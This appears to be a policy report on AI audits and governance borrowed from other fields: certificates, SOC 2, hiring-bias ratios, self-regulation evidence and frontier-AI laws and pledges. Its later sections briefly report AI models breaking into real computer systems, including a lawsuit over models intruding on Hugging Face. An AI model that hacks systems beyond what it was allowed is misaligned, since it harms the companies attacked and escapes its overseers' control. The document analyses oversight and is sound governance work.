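COSO's framework has since spread to other kinds of audit. The AICPA, the US accountants' institute, aligned its criteria for SOC 2 reports with the 2013 edition in a revision described in IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity* (2017). COSO has also published guidance on generative AI, with six steps from governing to monitoring. Deloitte, one of the largest audit firms, tells clients in *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* that they can readily turn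 these steps into a workplan, and that external auditors can use them to understand how a company has introduced AI. If a listed company uses generative AI to prepare its accounts, its auditor could ask about these steps under a law that doesn't mention AI.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, comes closer to what an auditor needs because it sets requirements. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a study of the auditors, law firms and other bodies that check AI, lists the main ones: an organisation must assign responsibility for AI, assess the impact of its systems, manage risks throughout the systems' life and document its policies. A certifier can confirm that the organisation does these things.

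The certificate covers the management system, not the behaviour of any model. Companies A and B accept very different error rates, but both could be certified because the standard sets no maximum error rate for medical summaries. A certifier would check that each company had set a limit, tested its tool and recorded the decision. Langenbucher warns that the public assumes a certificate covers more than the narrow task the certifier performed.

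The company also chooses the scope, which is the set of products, offices and activities the management system includes. Company A could therefore certify its development team and leave out the staff who handle error reports. The company then goes through the standard's list of controls and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it has left any out. A hospital can learn much more from the scope and this statement than from the certificate alone.

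European standards bodies have drafted a standard, prEN 18286, which Langenbucher describes as modelled on ISO/IEC 42001. They intend companies that follow it to be presumed to comply with the quality management requirements of the EU's AI Act. Washington's bill would create a similar presumption for companies that follow the AI RMF.

### SOC 2 reports and the draft AI criteria

A SOC 2 report is an attestation, not a certificate. The company describes its system and controls, and an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are well designed. In a type 2 report, the more demanding version, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often several months.

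Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A hospital worried about missing allergies would want processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately. Company A could leave that category out and still truthfully advertise a SOC 2 report.

The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria to address AI. Its October draft adds points on AI governance, model monitoring, training data, automated decisions and attacks such as prompt manipulation (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The institute is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the changes, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though accountants may adopt them earlier. Hospitals may therefore have to wait until 2028 before SOC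 2 reports routinely address these AI risks. In November the institute began a second consultation, on how companies describe their systems in these reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

Even then, a company may not need a control for each AI item. The items are "points of focus", which help an auditor interpret the broader criteria. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, an accounting firm's summary of earlier guidance, says that a company's controls need not address every point if they materially meet the criteria. If the AICPA keeps this approach, Company A could get a favourable opinion without a specific control against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. The auditors' own criteria would then retain some of the flexibility of "where appropriate".

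The AICPA also warns, in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, that some accountants rely too heavily on software platforms and produce identical risk assessments, sample sizes, tests and reports for different clients. It classes such work as "nonconforming", meaning that it does not meet professional standards. A hospital gains little from a report whose tests would be the same for any other kind of business. The AICPA planned outreach, starting in June 2026, to the accountants who review other firms' SOC 2 work, and it suggests that a reviewer who sees warning signs compare about five of a firm's engagements. The article does not estimate how common the problem is.

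### Who accredits and pays the auditors

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards but does not certify anyone. Private certifiers do that, and accreditation bodies, mainly ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check that the certifiers are competent and impartial. Certifiers can operate without accreditation, so buyers need to check for it. Accountants licensed by US states perform SOC 2 audits and review one another's work.

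The EU's AI Act adds certifiers called notified bodies, which a public authority must approve. They must be independent of the companies they assess and must not have helped design the system. But the makers of most high-risk systems can assess their own systems instead.

Under all these arrangements, the company usually pays for its own assessment. The traditional defence is that an auditor with hundreds of clients has more to lose from a damaged reputation than it can gain by pleasing one client. Langenbucher, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, doubts that this works as well for AI. New specialist firms have little reputation to lose, so it may be rational for them to attract customers with lenient reports. Established firms have more reputation to lose, but they may also sell consulting to the companies they audit. And because most AI audits are optional, a company that expects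 a bad result can skip the audit. The argument is legal and theoretical, and the paper does not measure how often auditors are lenient.

A listed company cannot refuse a financial audit. Sarbanes-Oxley put a committee of the company's board in charge of the auditor, barred auditors from selling many consulting services to their audit clients, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. No equivalent set of rules covers AI auditors in general. The software platforms used for SOC 2 create another conflict of interest, because an accountant who gets most of her clients from one platform has reason to avoid becoming known for slow or critical reports. The Journal of Accountancy lists referrals and advertising among the threats to accountants' independence.

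Law firms are entering the market too. The AI Act, for example, requires some organisations to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights, which takes legal judgement as well as technical tests. Langenbucher expects teams of lawyers and engineers to struggle at first, because the meanings of "fairness" and "explainability" are much less settled than that of "materiality" is for accountants.

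A breast implant scandal shows how little a certifier may have to check. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made implants from industrial silicone instead of approved medical silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had assessed the company under EU rules. A woman who sued TÜV argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to examine the implants or business records, or to make unannounced visits. German courts then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. EU rules now require unannounced visits to makers of medical devices.

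Langenbucher opposes making AI auditors strictly liable, meaning liable for harm even if they were careful. She argues that the rules are so unsettled that auditors could not predict what a court would expect and would protect themselves with excessive checks. She would instead require auditors to be accredited and independent, and to publish their general methods while keeping each client's details confidential. Companies would also set up a body like an audit committee to deal with their auditors.

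Eckstein and Shapira (2024) argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that authorities should treat a company leniently for using outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or are at least subject to transparency. Ohio's and Texas's safe harbours contain no such condition, so a company could support its defence with a report from an auditor who risked very little by giving approval.

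### Does an audit reward what is easy to document?

Accountants argue that AI needs independent checks like those they already provide for other systems. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), a press release for a joint paper with the AICPA, describes such checks as confirmation that complex systems "are designed and operating as intended". Both bodies represent people who would sell this service, and the AICPA has since partnered with the company behind AIUC-1, as Bramwell reported.

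Their interest does not make the argument wrong, since a company can assess itself very inaccurately, as the defence contractor MORSECORP did. An auditor would ask Company B for the records of its 2,000 checks. A company that had only claimed to run them would have to forge records or admit that it had none, so even a narrow audit can expose this kind of false claim.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a bias audit that compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75, which anyone with the data can check. But Langenbucher points out that the ratio captures only some forms of discrimination. The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject almost every applicant over 50 without the audit showing it. An employer judged on this ratio has more reason to improve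 it than to look for problems the audit doesn't cover.

A buyer can reduce this problem by putting the result it cares about into the criteria. Suppose a hospital's contract required doctors to check 2,000 randomly chosen summaries each quarter and allowed serious errors in no more than 1% of them. An accountant could verify that the sample was random, that qualified doctors did the checking and that the company counted the errors correctly. With a true error rate of 2%, Company A would expect about 40 serious errors, twice the 20 the contract allowed, and better paperwork would not help it pass.

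## Does guidance still work outside the sector it was written for?

New York City's audits of hiring tools use a ratio that federal agencies adopted in 1978 to help them spot possible discrimination by employers. Programmers have since built the ratio into software as a general test of fairness, mostly without the exceptions the agencies attached to it. The guidance lost much of its meaning outside its original setting.

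Joining a voluntary programme seems to improve an organisation's performance mainly when someone outside the organisation checks what it does. Some of the most useful evidence on this comes from pollution and data security.

### A warning sign for investigators

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court held that the ban covers "disparate impact", which means a neutral-looking requirement can be illegal if it excludes one group more than another without good reason. The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither had much to do with performance.

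A disparate impact case now has three steps. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. But a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An employer can keep a test that falls below 80% by "validating" it, for instance with data showing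 that people who score well do the job well.

The EEOC states in its 2026 regulatory plan that Title VII lets it issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Its four-fifths rule was therefore guidance from the start.

### Why the ratio alone misleads

Suppose two employers use automated tools to choose whom to interview.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
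| Women selected | 6 of 20 (30%) | 3,400 of 10,000 (34%) |
| Men selected | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4,000 of 10,000 (40%) |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Result under the 80% threshold | Warning | No warning |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if the tool treated both groups alike | 74% | Less than one in a trillion |

The small employer gets a warning about a gap that could easily be due to chance. If its tool had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.875. The large employer gets no warning, although its gap is almost certainly not due to chance and its tool would have selected 600 more women if it had selected them at the same rate as men. This gap doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because the tool might measure something the job requires.

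The ratio also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. A tool that selects 98% of men and 90% of women has a selection ratio of 0.92, well above the threshold, but it rejects women five times as often as men.

### From legal rule to software

In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a formula. A data set "has disparate impact" if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is no more than 80% of the majority's. Software developers adopted the idea. IBM's free toolkit AI Fairness 360, for example, calculates the ratio of these two rates and calls it "disparate impact".

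Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that the formula omits most of the content of the law whose name it keeps. A court first has to decide whom to compare. If women say that a fire department in Brooklyn discriminates against them, the comparison could be with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Some claims have failed because the plaintiff chose too broad a group. Courts also give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the 80% threshold, which Watkins and colleagues call neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

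The formula even changed the arithmetic, because it compares the minority with the majority, whereas the agencies compared each group with the one that had the highest selection rate. Suppose most applicants are men, and an employer selects 30% of the men and 40% of the women. The 1978 rule divides the men's rate by the women's and gets 0.75, which triggers a warning about the men, while the formula divides the women's rate by the men's and gets 1.33, which triggers no warning.

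Watkins and colleagues consider only how courts use the rule, although it was originally meant for regulators. They also slightly overstate their case by calling the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. In 1988, four Supreme Court justices described the 80% threshold as no more than a "rule of thumb" for courts, which still gives it a small role.

Most importantly, the formula leaves out the employer's chance to justify its test. Under the guidelines, a ratio of 0.75 leads to further questions, and a good justification can resolve them. A developer who treats 0.8 as a pass mark can only change who gets selected until the ratio reaches it. That might remove an unfair barrier, but it might also make a useful test worse.

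### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City wrote the ratio into a binding law, Local Law 144 of 2021, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the nation. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law sets no minimum for the ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it, although rejected applicants might cite the figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

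Few employers have published audit reports or notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it.

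Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with lower ratios decided the law didn't apply to them or stopped using the tool. If so, the 1978 threshold was affecting what employers published even though the city had not adopted it.

Weak enforcement made it safer for companies to say nothing. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The responsible city agency has since become more assertive in general. In a November 2026 alert, *Don't Try This in New York City*, the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect tougher enforcement under the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has a larger budget and more staff.

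Even a published audit can miss a great deal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city does not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An audit of the tool alone would not show if recruiters overruled it mostly in favour of men. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the problems they met. They work for an audit firm that sells software for complying with the law.

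Tools that score applicants instead of selecting them create another difficulty. The city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if a tool scores 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and half of each group lands above the median, the groups' rates are equal and the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 20 of them are women, then 2% of the women and 8% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

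### The federal retreat

The federal government now rejects the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. An executive order of April 2025 aimed to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. The opinion's main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam partly because it feared a lawsuit after white firefighters outperformed others. The office would use statistical disparities only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination, and would presume that hiring tests are related to the job.

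The Justice Department also objects to the burden of validation, for which the guidelines list up to 34 "essential" items of documentation. Under the guidelines, an employer can keep a useful test with a low ratio by validating it, but the software formula omits validation. A developer who adjusts selections to reach a ratio of 0.8 is therefore doing something closer to what the department objects to than an employer who validates a test.

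In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) defends disparate impact as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated decisions. Software can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and intent would then be very hard to prove.

The opinion does not have the force of law (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026), so employers can still lose disparate impact cases. But agencies have begun to act on it. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the change has limited practical impact on private employers. The FTC has also given up disparate impact cases (Law360,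 *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. It sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but had apparently not published a final rule by early December. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue after the rescission. Employers would lose the accepted method for proving that a test is job-related, and it is unclear whether courts would keep using that method.

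Despite this, the ratio remains in fairness software and in New York City's law. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), published two months after the Justice Department's opinion, still presents its method as compatible with the four-fifths rule.

### Do adopters perform better?

The British government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme for basic security, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations may be more likely to join, so the scheme may not account for the whole difference.

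A programme that does nothing can appear to prevent breaches if careful companies are more likely to join it. In a group of 200 companies, for example, half might be careful, with a 2% chance of a breach each year, and half careless, with a 10% chance. If 80 of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones joined, members would have an average breach rate of 3.6%, which is 57% lower than the 8.4% rate for everyone else. Researchers try to remove this selection effect by comparing organisations with their own past, by matching similar ones, or by modelling the decision to join.

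The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the opposite selection effect. The US industry's trade association launched it in 1988, four years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and community relations. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that about 3,600 facilities, owned by some 1,500 firms, had to report to the government. They found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and that members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. In those years the programme did not require outside verification, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow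 the codes.

Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) supports the result for pollution. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study they found that membership cut accidents by roughly two thirds. Members may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while neighbours bear much of the harm from emissions. The chemical industry wrote Responsible Care for itself, so the pollution results show that guidance can fail even in the sector it was designed for.

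ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management published in 1996, is closer to the AI frameworks because organisations in any industry can use it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets requirements for management, not results. Certification requires an outside audit. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied its effects in two 2005 papers. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* found that, among about 3,700 US facilities, certified ones complied better with environmental regulations. *Covenants with Weak Swords* found that, among more than 3,000 major sources of air pollution, certified facilities reduced emissions more than others. Both results held after Potoski and Prakash modelled the decision to get certified, though such models can't rule out every hidden difference between certified and uncertified facilities.

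Potoski and Prakash call ISO 14001 a "weak sword" because it requires outside audits but doesn't require companies to publish the results. Responsible Care in the 1990s required neither audits nor publication, and the contrast suggests that even modest verification helps, though the programmes also differed in their industries, members and dates. A comparison of four trade-association programmes by Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) suggests that sanctions help too. The forest industry's programme, which expelled members that failed to comply, attracted cleaner companies, whereas Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones. A company that doesn't intend to change has less reason to join if it expects to be expelled.

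Regulators can also make organizations more likely to keep voluntary promises. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities that had committed to police their own compliance with environmental law. Those under heavy government surveillance were more likely to follow through, but those that had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to. Regular inspection therefore seems to work better than using threats to obtain a commitment, and a voluntary framework may be less effective when it spreads to a sector with no inspectors.

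### Security programmes in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on data security because US law requires them to report breaches. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson studied hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records, including a security risk analysis. They compared changes in breaches at these hospitals with changes at matched hospitals that had not attested. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose before they fell, perhaps because the hospitals got better at noticing them. Attestation had no detectable link with deliberate breaches by insiders.

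Corey Angst and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 recorded breaches. Using more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology worked better in hospitals that had built security into their routines than in those the researchers classed as "symbolic" adopters. However, they identified symbolic adopters from characteristics such as size, age and ownership rather than by observing what staff did.

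Neither study tests NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and the federal government paid hospitals to meet the records standards, so adoption was not purely voluntary. Still, the studies suggest that a security programme can have real but uneven effects. A similar study of the AI RMF would need a measure of harm that companies can't withhold, such as serious errors per 100,000 medical summaries.

### How symbolic compliance becomes legal compliance

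The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that courts often fail to notice when adoption is symbolic, and that companies' own practices gradually shape what judges think the law requires. She called this "legal endogeneity" and set out the argument most fully in *Working Law* (2016).

The process begins with a vague law, in this case the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without explaining in detail what employers had to do. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to other employers, partly by emphasising the risk of lawsuits. As the practices spread, they came to look like what any responsible employer would do, and employers cited them in court as evidence of fair treatment. Judges first mentioned the practices, then treated them as relevant, and finally deferred to them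 without asking whether they worked.

Edelman and colleagues tested this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) with a representative sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred more over time, and were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little clout and when they had to rule on features of the organisation they could not observe directly. The study covers only cases that produced an opinion, and it cannot show how many of the employers that benefited had discriminated.

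The Supreme Court made part of this process explicit in 1998, when *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* gave employers a defence against some claims of harassment by supervisors. An employer that has not dismissed, demoted or similarly punished the worker can avoid liability if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the worker unreasonably failed to use its procedures. A written policy helps prove reasonable care, even though many workers may not trust the complaint procedure enough to use it.

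The same could happen with AI frameworks, since a judge cannot easily see how carefully a company tested its model. If most suppliers of medical software adopted the AI RMF, Company A's committee minutes and risk register might begin to look like proof of care, even though the company tested only 50 summaries.

Courts do not always defer, though. In *Patco*, the judges ruled against a bank that had bought the recommended security tools but ignored their warnings.

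## How has borrowed guidance entered frontier AI governance?

When the first frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) were released, no agency examined their developers the way regulators examine banks. Legislators, executives and the White House have since made rules for these developers, often borrowing from other fields. California, New York and the EU refer to outside standards in their laws. Anthropic modelled part of its safety policy on a laboratory manual's precautions. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 resembles the auditing of a listed company's accounts, though no known source shows that its drafters copied anything.

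### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people. They must also explain in the framework how they approach outside standards, including "industry-consensus best practices". The act does not list which documents qualify, and developers do not have to adopt any of them.

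This duty is stronger than it seems, because a developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. If a developer writes that it will test every new model with a NIST method before release and then skips the test, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A rival that writes only that it considered NIST's method and preferred its own has not promised to use NIST's. California has therefore made voluntary standards binding on the companies that commit to them. Like the FTC's power over broken promises, this gives a cautious company a reason to commit to less.

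Another provision could give federal guidance legal force more directly. California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting serious AI incidents if it is at least about as strict as the state's own reporting rules. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. A developer that makes this declaration and fails to follow the document violates the California act, even if the document isn't binding under federal law.

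Private plaintiffs have also begun to cite the act. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over its models breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main claim rests on a computer fraud law, but the plaintiffs cite the frontier act to argue that the models' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI.

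New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Fryc, it requires developers to disclose how they "handle" incorporating outside standards. The state assigned oversight of developers to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office's staff may carry over some banking practices, such as asking for evidence that someone independent has checked a model, but it is too early to tell.

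Congress could still override both acts. The White House has proposed that Congress pre-empt state AI laws, but in July AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* listed the plan as not yet enacted. In late September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives outside standards more legal weight than either state does. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that the developer meets the legal duties the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under its timetable the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. But the standards bodies have apparently not yet published a harmonised standard for these models, so their developers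 cannot yet rely on the presumption.

Until they do, developers can use a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it obeys the law. Parrillo's bankers were in a similar position when they considered departing from guidance. Frontier developers now face pressure to follow the code because the European regulator can keep questioning them, and NIST's AI RMF lacks that source of pressure.

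### Standards in the companies' own policies

Much of what these laws require began as company policy. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls the policy the first frontier safety framework and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. GovAI adds that the frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

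This makes California's phrase "industry-consensus best practices" partly circular, because a developer can satisfy the disclosure duty by describing practices that it and its competitors wrote. Edelman found that employers' own procedures similarly shaped what judges took employment law to require. That took decades, whereas frontier developers' policies entered statute in about two years.

The companies have borrowed outside guidance mainly to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), security for the company's more dangerous models was to align, where appropriate, with guidance including ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and NIST's SP 800-53. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security levels from RAND, a research organisation. RAND had defined the levels by the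 strength of the attackers a company could withstand, from amateurs to the most capable governments.

These references probably constrained the companies little. Anthropic could decide which parts applied because its text said "where appropriate", and Google presented its levels as recommendations. Neither text clearly made a model's release depend on meeting an outside standard in full. The companies mostly wrote their own thresholds for when a model becomes too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, because there was little to borrow. Bank examiners know what an excessive loan loss looks like, but no older industry had needed to decide how much help software may give with a biological weapon.

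### Safety levels from the laboratory

The best-known case of a company borrowing guidance for its AI policy is Anthropic's use of a biosafety manual. Two US health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, have published the manual since 1984. It sorts laboratory work into four biosafety levels. At level 2, staff who handle salmonella wear gloves and coats and keep the public out. At level 4, staff who handle Ebola work in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. The manual is advisory, but under federal rules on the most dangerous pathogens, laboratories should consider it when writing their safety plans. It had therefore moved from voluntary guidance toward a de facto standard, much as the AI RMF did, long before Anthropic used it.

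Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on these biosafety levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle as a conditional commitment to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The ASL-3 safeguards were more demanding than those for ASL-2, and the company first applied them in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

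The analogy worked less well at the higher levels. Anthropic specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and later levels open, because it was hard to choose the right safeguards for models several generations away. The biosafety manual was easier to write because it covered organisms that scientists had already studied, with records of how laboratory workers had been infected. A laboratory also usually knows which organism it has, whereas an AI developer has to infer from tests what its model can do, and may miss something.

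Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is no longer organised around the levels. Its main sections cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. In the table of contents, the levels appear only in the title of an appendix, "Notes on ASLs".

GovAI thought on balance that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but said the effect of the rewrite would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. California's act allows a large developer to weaken the commitments in its framework, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

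Newer versions of Anthropic's policy look more like corporate audit than biosafety. The policy now has rules for selecting outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, giving them access and deciding what their reviews cover. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers. This resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley rule that puts a board committee in charge of a listed company's auditor, but it is weaker because Anthropic still selects the reviewers.

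### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, extends the idea of an outside check to six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into real computer systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page, "deliberately light-touch" pact.

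The idea for the AI industry pledge came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation at a state dinner the week before, and *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) identifies the other person as Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft. Microsoft's heads and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. Meta had refused to sign the EU's much longer code a year earlier.

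webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company promised. The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them.

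| Layer | Promise in September | Deadline set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
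| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December; no date for finishing the assessment |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and the auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January |

Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The auditor could help write those standards during that month, but it would then be judging its own advice.

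The accord creates no legal duties, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), though President Trump called it "morally binding". The FTC could in principle act on a broken promise, but Duball points out that Trump did not name it among the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, objected that the accord had no penalties or timeline. Khanna (2026) also argued that the government does not let airlines certify their own planes. The December dates partly answer his complaint about timing, but companies still face no penalties for missing them.

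The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to write these steps into law over time. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. Whatever they agree on could count as an "industry-consensus best practice" in California, so the accord may gain some legal weight there without new legislation.

### Banking's three lines of defence

Several features of the accord resemble the "three lines of defence", a way of dividing responsibility for risk that became common in banking before other industries adopted it. In a bank, the first line is the department that takes the risk, such as the lending department, and applies the everyday controls. The second line consists of risk and compliance staff who set limits and challenge the lenders' decisions. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the first two do their jobs and reports to the board. Under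 SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, internal auditors should likewise evaluate a bank's model risk management instead of repeating the validators' work.

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, promoted the three lines of defence model to organisations of every kind in a 2013 position paper. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, applied it to AI companies. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) focused on the third line, internal audit. Schuett argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that frontier developers did not seem to follow best practice in governing risk. The paper also warned that senior managers can capture internal auditors, and that the benefit of internal audit depends on whether the people involved can recognise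 an ineffective practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) found that assurance for frontier AI was still largely confined to narrow technical areas.

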